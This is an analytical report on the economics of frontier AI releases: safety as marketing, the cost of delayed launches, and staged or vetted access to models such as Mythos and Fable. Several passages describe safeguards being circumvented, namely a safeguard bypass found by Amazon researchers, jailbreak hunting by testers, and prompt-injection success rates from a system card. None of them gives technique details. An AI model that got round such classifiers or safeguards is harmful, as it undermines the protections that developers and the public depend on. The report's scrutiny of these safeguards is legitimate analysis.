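Consumer authorities have acted against some exaggerated claims about AI. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. The FTC's order barred Workado from making claims about the product's effectiveness without reliable evidence, and required it to keep that evidence and email customers about the settlement.

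Italy's competition and consumer authority opened a case against DeepSeek in June 2025, alleging that the company did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer warnings.

The FTC has also acted on subscription terms outside AI. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The settlement required a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

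These cases have limited bearing on how developers sell frontier models. The scores in a benchmark table are usually real, and selective comparison is the more likely fault. The Amazon case concerned how customers join and leave a subscription, not whether a seller can change how much a fixed monthly fee buys.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. Anthropic then found that safety helped sell its own products. Kahn reports that many business customers thought Claude was harder to manipulate into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or giving instructions for a bioweapon. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered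 Claude more secure.

It is unclear how many sales are due to safety. Kahn concludes that Claude won business customers largely because it did better at the tasks they cared about, above all coding. The design company Figma, for example, chose Claude for one product because of the quality of its code. "Safety" also means different things to different people. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and keeps secrets. A company can provide that without solving the problem that may worry a safety researcher more, which is that a model might hide its objectives from its developer.

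Anthropic also tells investors about its commitment to safety. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes the company's status as a public benefit corporation as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. A public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

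The same reputation can also lose customers. Anthropic rejected a condition that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a security risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" even if the company wins in court, and that customers might delay or abandon purchases.

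Safeguards can put off buyers too. Anthropic needs to monitor traffic to its models to detect misuse, such as criminals using a customer's stolen credentials, but many businesses want zero data retention, meaning that the developer keeps no record of what they send. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise, announced in September 2026, in which the data needed to detect misuse stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. The company had worked on the system with more than 100 customers. Until it was ready, Anthropic relaxed its monitoring by letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, which presumably made misuse of their accounts harder to spot.

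Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively. On this view, sincerity and self-interest reinforce each other, because people who believe the most careful company should lead the industry can regard almost any commercial success as good for safety.

### Are warnings advertising?

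The sharpest dispute over Anthropic's motives followed its announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when it restricted access to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Altman had a competing product to sell, and he promoted OpenAI's preference for broader releases in the same interview. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", Entrepreneur reported. Sacks had explained this charge in an earlier dispute, arguing that by playing up threats, Anthropic builds support for rules it can meet more easily than its rivals can.

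Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about system cards. It says that developers publish these reports voluntarily and that alarming stories in them are free publicity for a model's abilities. It cites an anecdote in the GPT-4 system card that left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. The omission made the model look more independent than it was, whether or not OpenAI intended that. The point about voluntary publication is weaker now, because a California law that took effect in 2026 requires developers of powerful models to disclose what they are doing to prevent catastrophes.

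The Montreal AI Ethics Institute places the Mythos warning in an older tradition of selling technology through "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase the former IBM engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s. The comparison is imperfect because the phrase usually describes a seller who makes customers nervous about a competitor's product, but Anthropic was raising fears about its own.

Marcus, another sceptic, points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who would pay. Both facts are also compatible with a sincere warning. Investors would pay more for a company with an unusually capable model even if it had announced the model quietly, and a cautious developer would add safeguards before a wider release. Marcus's stronger objection, in *Three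 reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, is that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in simplified tests.

*AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their…*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI executives' warnings are not just marketing. If talk of doom sold AI products well, we would expect all developers to use it, yet Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, spent years ridiculing it. The warnings should also peak when companies are raising money, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a very optimistic essay about AI in 2024, during heavy fundraising.

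The first argument is only partly convincing. Meta was giving its models away for anyone to run, so calling them dangerous would have invited demands that it stop. But fear could still be good advertising for a company that sells controlled access and is known for caution. The second argument relies on a single essay, but that essay counts against the idea that Anthropic raises alarm whenever it needs money.

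Some people who had no product to sell took the Mythos warning seriously. Willison, the programmer who later tested GPT-6.2, thought the restriction was necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported similar concern among security specialists, though its author disclosed being engaged to an Anthropic employee.

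Outsiders could at first check little of what Anthropic said about Mythos. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, but 99% of them were still unfixed and the company had not reported how many had been confirmed. A responsible company would withhold the details of unfixed flaws so that criminals could not use them, but a company that was exaggerating would also benefit from withholding them, so outsiders could not tell from this whether Anthropic was exaggerating.

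Later tests by outsiders can show whether the warning was accurate, but an accurate warning can still be good advertising. The company's motive would be easier to judge from internal records showing who proposed the restriction, how much revenue the company expected to lose, and whether it decided in advance which safeguards a wider release would require. The critics would have a strong case if marketing staff had proposed the restriction and nobody had set conditions for lifting it. It would count in Anthropic's favour if safety staff had insisted on the restriction over the objections of colleagues with customers waiting. How much the company gave up also matters, because a company without enough chips to serve a model widely loses little by restricting it.

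Comparing warnings across many launches would also help show whether they are sincere or mainly promotional. The severity of sincere warnings should match test results, including results that make a product harder to sell. Warnings meant mainly as promotion should cluster around fundraising and launches, and be weaker or absent where they might frighten buyers.

Anthropic's prospectus, written for potential shareholders, is a partial test of whether the company sees fear as good marketing. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in it that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal reason to list risks, since investors may sue over those they leave out, so the warning alone proves little. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. His reading is hard to reconcile with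 the idea that Anthropic thinks fear helps sell shares, though it may still think fear helps sell models.

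## Why developers need revenue soon, and what a delay costs

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but both still made an operating loss. They pay for chips and training well before customers pay for the resulting model. A late launch therefore delays income while most of the bills continue, and a rival may win the customers in the meantime.

### Revenue and where it comes from

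Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 left out the third quarter. Coverage at the time, including Mowshowitz's, put the quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to show slightly higher revenue of $16.956 billion, up 47% and about twelve times the figure of a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI's revenue grew at about the same pace, by nearly 50%, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

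These totals overstate the gap between the two companies. Anthropic's revenue includes its cloud partners' sales of its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

OpenAI earns about half its revenue from businesses and half from consumers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that business revenue had doubled in a quarter, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). If business revenue is now about $5 billion, it rose from about $2.5 billion in the previous quarter, when total revenue was $6.7 billion. Businesses would have supplied roughly three-quarters of the growth, and consumer revenue, which includes subscriptions, would have risen by about a fifth.

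Anthropic depends on businesses even more. SemiAnalysis estimates that subscriptions bring in only about 10% of its revenue. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to the end of September, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million. For both companies, most of the growth that depends on a launch comes from business customers rather than people on $20 or $200 plans.

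### Bills that come before the revenue

A developer has to pay to build a model before it knows whether anyone will want it. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing, including for the development of new models, and had revenue of $11.5 billion, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that summarises reporting by the news site The Information. Anthropic has told partners that its gross margin on existing models is about 75%, meaning it keeps about 75 cents of each dollar after the direct costs of providing the service. A model is therefore very profitable once it goes on sale, but it brings in nothing while it is still in testing.

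Chips are scarce, so developers reserve them years ahead. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, but that figure is out of date. The amended prospectus puts the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The final version raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*. As recently as September, Almazora (2026) reported a much smaller sum in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

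The $895 billion in commitments stretches over about two decades. Spread evenly, that would be about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The actual payments will vary from year to year, and Anthropic would find them hard to meet if its growth stopped for long.

Long contracts lower the price of each chip, but the developer has to pay whether or not its next model is ready. Renting chips at short notice avoids that commitment but costs far more. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

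Anthropic could still afford a delay. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in the third quarter and exceeded its revenue. At that rate, it loses about $5 billion every six weeks. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and investors will keep covering such losses only while they expect much higher revenue later.

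### How long a lead lasts, and how fast customers leave

OpenAI's recovery in 2026 suggests that good launches bring in a lot of revenue. Its revenue grew 18% in the second quarter and nearly 50% in the third. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the change to demand for newer models and business products. OpenAI had also cut prices, so the newer models can't account for all of the growth.

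The advantage from a launch does not last. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from the spring, estimated that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months. Taken literally, that means a finished model would lose 8% to 15% of its lead during a six-week wait. The pace was even faster in November, when the two companies released their flagships eight days apart.

Some buyers have switched developers, though PitchBook's analysts had expected customers to stay even after a developer lost its lead. The analysts argued that companies had built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so deeply into their software and compliance systems that a better model elsewhere would not replace it. The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* reported that at Rippling, which makes human-resources software, the share of engineers' coding work done by Anthropic's models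 fell from 57% in May to 18% in October, while OpenAI's share rose from 16% to 52%.

Replit, which sells an AI coding app, had also planned to stay with Anthropic. In August it chose OpenAI's Luna model for a free version of its app, partly because OpenAI had cut Luna's token costs by 80% (Forlini, 2026, *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*). OpenAI also offered Replit more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year. Anthropic would not extend an earlier discount unless Replit agreed to spend more, and Replit moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI. Parekh writes that the code changes took hours and the products a few days, less time than Replit had needed to negotiate its previous contract with Anthropic.

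Both companies switched to save money, and neither account suggests that Anthropic lost their business by launching a model late. Replit is also unusually likely to switch because it resells AI models inside its own app, so any discount from a developer adds directly to its profit. Most of Anthropic's business has been growing. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September, which means that its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much.

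The threat of switching costs Anthropic money even when customers stay. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### What a six-week delay would cost

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model and holds it back for six weeks of further testing. Growth of 47% a quarter is about 3% a week, which compounds to about 19% over six weeks. If the delay stopped all growth, weekly revenue would end the six weeks about 16% below its trend (1/1.19 ≈ 0.84). The earlier growth figure of 45% a quarter also gives 16%.

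Anthropic's revenue averaged $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. From that level, six weeks without growth would cost it about $0.9 billion in revenue. If growth then resumed at the old rate but revenue never caught up to its earlier path, the company would lose about $4 billion more over the next 13 weeks.

These figures are an upper bound on the growth a delay could cost, and the actual loss is probably much smaller. The old models stay on sale, and existing customers can keep increasing their use of them. Some buyers will wait for the new model and spend the money later. When chips are short, the company may be unable to serve all the demand a launch attracts. Anthropic's engineers can also use a model before its release, so a later launch need not slow the research that the model helps with.

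A real interruption in June 2026 supports the lower estimate. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models on 12 June, and they were still unavailable when an online essay, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, appeared later that month. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the next quarter, down from 144% in the quarter before. The suspension may explain some of the slowdown, but it did not stop growth.

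The calculation doesn't account for customers who leave during the delay. If enough of them did, revenue would fall rather than stay flat. A contract the size of Replit's is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic would have to lose about seven such customers for its revenue to fall by 1%.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an expert on AI standards proposes that before a company approves any launch, its finance chief should model a 90-day delay. The finance chief would work out which computing bills continue, what the company still owes its customers, and what happens to cash and staff pay. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing for 90 days, it would end up about 32% below trend. Sharma worries that a board with no money set aside for a delay has in effect already chosen to launch on time.

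### What Anthropic has told investors about holding models back

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of some of these losses. It says safety measures may slow the company's progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, and cites a delay of more than a month in training a new model while the company improved security. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Based on such assessments, the company decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. A board committee helps oversee safety and security.

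These warnings give Anthropic some legal protection, since shareholders who bought after reading them would find it harder to complain about a late launch, but they do not commit the company to any delay. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too, although the training delay was a small step toward slowing down.

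Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's main business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If he is right, a delay in training would set back every later model, in addition to losing a few weeks of sales. Delaying the release of a trained model would do less damage, provided the company's researchers could use it in the meantime.

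### What the stock listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), which makes a delay easier to afford. But investors now reprice the company every trading day, so employees who argue for a delay can see what it might do to their own savings. The shares closed the first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The investment firm Needham set a target of $150, and employees could sell 10% of their shares that day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026).

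A listed company also reports its results every quarter, so a short delay can look worse than it is. If a model due on 1 September slips by six weeks, none of its sales appear in the third-quarter results, and investors may mistake the shortfall for weak demand. Investors were already growing nervous about AI spending before the listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts* argued that Anthropic must now expand in other fields as quickly as it did in coding to justify its valuation. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, but it still needs to show private investors good growth.

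Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some protection from this pressure. Because it is a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who delay a launch for safety can therefore defend the decision as part of their job. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock for this reason. But the duty does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and directors who favoured speed could say they had considered them all.

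Public shareholders also have little voting power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The company's seven co-founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to its filing. A fund unhappy about a late launch therefore cannot replace the board, but it can sell its shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reward staff with stock.

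The founders face fewer restraints. Mowshowitz writes that they can overrule the Trust with the employees' support. Employees own shares, so they have their own financial interests to consider. The Trust also has only a limited role in individual releases. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the Trust must both approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks other developers already create. Competition makes that argument especially tempting, so the extra approval is useful there.

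Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement themselves. Sharma explains that they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing, and keep that stake throughout the case. Few investors could afford such a stake in a company that sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

### What a public failure would cost

Large customers give developers a reason to be careful as well as quick. A company that pays Anthropic $10 million a year has probably built Anthropic's models into work that its own customers rely on. If it can switch developers in a few days to get a discount, it can switch just as quickly after a serious fault. Sharma recommends that companies buying AI negotiate for notice when promised protections change and, where possible, the right to end the contract. Such terms would make careless releases more expensive for the developer.

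Anthropic acknowledges the danger in its prospectus, describing its safeguards as incomplete and saying people have already got around them, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported. Nolan notes that the company also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Governments can add to the cost by ordering a model off the market, as happened in June. That may disrupt customers more than a late launch would, because they are already using the model.

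As a rough calculation, suppose a public failure would cost a developer $50 billion in lost business and market value. A delay that costs $0.9 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of failure by more than 1.8 percentage points. A $5 billion delay would have to reduce it by more than 10 points. Managers can estimate the cost of waiting from last quarter's growth, but they have to guess how bad a failure would be and how much six more weeks of testing would find. In a close decision, they may well give more weight to the cost they can measure.

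The developer would also bear only part of the damage. If a catastrophe were too large for insurers to cover, much of the loss would fall on people who are neither shareholders nor customers. A company that weighed only its own costs would therefore spend less time on testing than the public would want.

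## Who gets a new model first

A developer that isn't ready to sell a new model to everyone can sell it to some customers while it keeps testing. It can limit access by price, identity checks, location, or the number of customers its chips can serve. One restriction often serves several purposes, so outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone why the developer chose it. For example, a $200 plan brings in money and holds down demand while chips are short, and its subscribers find faults before the wider public does.

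### Paying for the best model

Anthropic rations its best model, Fable, by price. The Max and Ultra allowances cover it, but Pro subscribers need usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. If credits cost the same as API tokens, the $80 difference between Pro and Max would buy two million tokens of Fable's output. Credits therefore make sense for occasional use, but daily users are better off with Max.

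These terms resulted from a shortage of chips. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. API customers got the model with no end date. Subscribers got it for two weeks, after which they would need credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it to their plans. Anthropic kept extending the deadline, and in July the Free Press Journal counted three extensions and described users' growing frustration with short, last-minute renewals.

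Anthropic made Fable a permanent part of Max from 20 July and gave Pro subscribers a one-time $100 credit instead. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the decision to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning that few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. He wondered whether Anthropic would have to move chips from training to serve its subscribers. If so, Sol's launch changed how Anthropic divided its computing capacity, though not when it first released Fable.

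### Whether a high price makes a release safer

A high price limits how many people can use a model, but it does little to prevent misuse, because a criminal who expects to profit from an attack can easily afford $200. It does more to deter someone who needs many accounts. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* recounts that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. That many subscriptions would cost $480,000 a month at $20 each, or $4.8 million at $200 each. But Anthropic's $200 plan includes ten times the usage of its $20 plan, so a copier could manage with fewer accounts unless it needed to spread its requests across many to avoid detection.

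The most expensive plans also attract the heaviest users. When OpenAI opened its Deep Research tool to both of its main paid plans in February 2025, subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got 10 queries a month and subscribers to the $200 Pro plan got 120, according to Willison (2025). One Pro subscriber could run as many queries as 12 Plus subscribers. If Plus had 12 times as many subscribers as Pro, releasing the tool to Pro alone would have allowed half as many queries as releasing it to both plans.

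A fault that turns up once in every hundred thousand queries would therefore appear almost as quickly among Pro subscribers. Faults that depend on who is asking could stay hidden for longer. Teenagers and people in a mental health crisis rarely pay $200 a month for a research tool, so a trial among Pro subscribers would reveal little about how the model responds to these groups.

### Deep Research and the late system card

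On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that spends up to half an hour searching the web before writing a report. OpenAI offered it to Pro subscribers at once and said Plus and Team customers would be "next" (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area got access on 5 February.

OpenAI did not publish a system card with the launch. In *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz thought the tool was probably safe but asked how anyone outside the company would know. OpenAI had built it on o3, a model it had not yet released, and had published nothing about red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In a note added on 3 February and preserved in the forum post *OpenAI introduces deep research in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI said it had tested the underlying model and rated it "Medium" risk. It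 promised a system card when it widened access to Plus subscribers.

OpenAI opened Deep Research to all Plus subscribers on 25 February and published the system card the same day. By then, Pro subscribers had been using it for 23 days. OpenAI called the Pro release limited, although anyone with $200 could have joined.

According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company completed safety tests before the Pro launch, then did more human probing and automated testing before the wider launch. The card includes results for prompt injection, an attack in which a web page contains instructions meant to hijack the model. In one test using images, the attack worked in 5 of 27 attempts before OpenAI added its protections and in 1 of 38 afterwards. OpenAI never sold the unprotected version, so these figures do not show that Pro subscribers had a less safe tool. The card doesn't separate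 results obtained before the Pro launch on 2 February from later ones, so it is hard to judge how much the extra three weeks contributed.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic chose customers for Mythos by vetting them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Anthropic would give Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They would use it to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had a comparable model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a differential access programme. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it.

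Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. But it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. Anthropic thus named a condition for wider release in advance but did not define how well the safeguards had to work.

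The group of users grew slowly. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

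Anthropic wrote in the same announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for general release. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough.

Anthropic may have finished its tests in that week, but it also settled for deliberately broad safeguards, when on 2 June it had wanted them to be both strong and precise. Smaller AI systems called classifiers watched each conversation and sent an older model, Opus 4.8, requests that looked like hacking and most requests about biology or chemistry. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic wrote that it had wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In the month before launch, it had moved staff from other teams to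 double the number of people working on the problem.

Mythos 5, launched the same day, was the same underlying model as the public product, but with the cybersecurity classifiers turned off. Only Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable had revealed to Amazon. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's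 technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

In October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three tiers of vetted access that security teams can apply for. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 in most Claude apps, while biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research, so the safeguards seem to make little difference to users outside the fields they are meant to block.

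### OpenAI's vetted customers

OpenAI began vetting security customers two months before Glasswing, through a pilot it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from limiting what models can do towards verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities.

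Passing a check does not always bring much extra freedom. In August OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue members got GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its guardrails, and Red members got a special version, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the ordinary model answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login system, while the Blue version answered 2% and the Red version 95%.

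GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI gave Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government, and planned to widen access after watching how they used the model, Fortune (2026) reported. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Subscribers had it within about a week. Even that wait annoyed some users, and Altman apologised for it, as TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported.

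Glasswing partners had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Anthropic released a public model of the same class. A week is enough to scan some software for flaws, but probably not to repair it. Anthropic had found that checking, reporting and patching flaws took longer than finding them.

### Safety or a shortage of chips?

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview purely for safety. Some sceptics suspected the real reason was that it could not serve more customers, and Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that this accusation grew louder as Claude became less reliable. Stratechery argued that the restriction made economic sense because Anthropic was already short of chips for its existing models, and offering Mythos to flat-rate subscribers would have made the shortage much worse. It also argued that keeping the model from the public made it harder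 for rivals to copy, which would help Anthropic keep its prices up.

David Sacks and other government officials had similar doubts, believing that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Less than six weeks later, it said it was rationing Fable among subscribers because its capacity was limited. The two statements are compatible, because serving another 70 organisations takes far fewer chips than serving every subscriber.

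The terms of the June launch are better evidence. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model and the same price, so a security company would have needed about the same number of chips for either. Anthropic sold Fable to any API customer but limited Mythos to vetted partners. The risk of misuse, unlike a shortage of chips, can explain that difference.

The two explanations for April are harder to separate. If chips had been the only problem, Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone through the API and let the high price limit demand. But the price per token fell by 60% between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, which suggests that the newer model was much cheaper to run. Anthropic may therefore have solved its safeguards and capacity problems at about the same time, so the June release date fits either explanation. The $100 million in credits is also inconclusive. A company desperate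 for chips would be unlikely to give away computing time, but the credits were worth less than 1% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, and the partners did not have to use them all at once.

The safety explanation also depends on whether Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a broader review published two days after Fable 5's launch, covered the public evidence on two separate skills. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in.

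Mythos Preview was clearly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was much stronger than the early checkpoint used in several published tests. That checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, which is partly why some sceptics had thought the two models were equal.

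The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

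These findings support the decision to restrict the model. Once someone has published or leaked a flaw, a model that writes working exploits shortens the time defenders have to fix it, even if it is no better at finding new flaws. The findings do not rule out a chip shortage as a second reason. But the evidence as a whole suggests that safety determined who could use Mythos, while capacity, and later competition, determined which subscribers got Fable without paying extra.

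### What the extra weeks buy, and who misses out

Staged access lets a developer keep testing and improving its safeguards while some customers use the model and, in some cases, pay for it. Anthropic used the nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5 to develop the classifiers that made a general release possible. It also heard from partners about how the model performed on real software.

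But the partners were using the model without the safeguards that Anthropic was building for the public. From their nine weeks of work, Anthropic could learn what the model could do, but much less about whether the classifiers would withstand determined users. Before launch, Anthropic had outside testers spend more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. They did not find one, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test. The government then learned of Amazon's narrower bypass within three days of the launch. If a developer wants the early stage to test its safeguards, some early users have to work with the safeguards on and try to break them.

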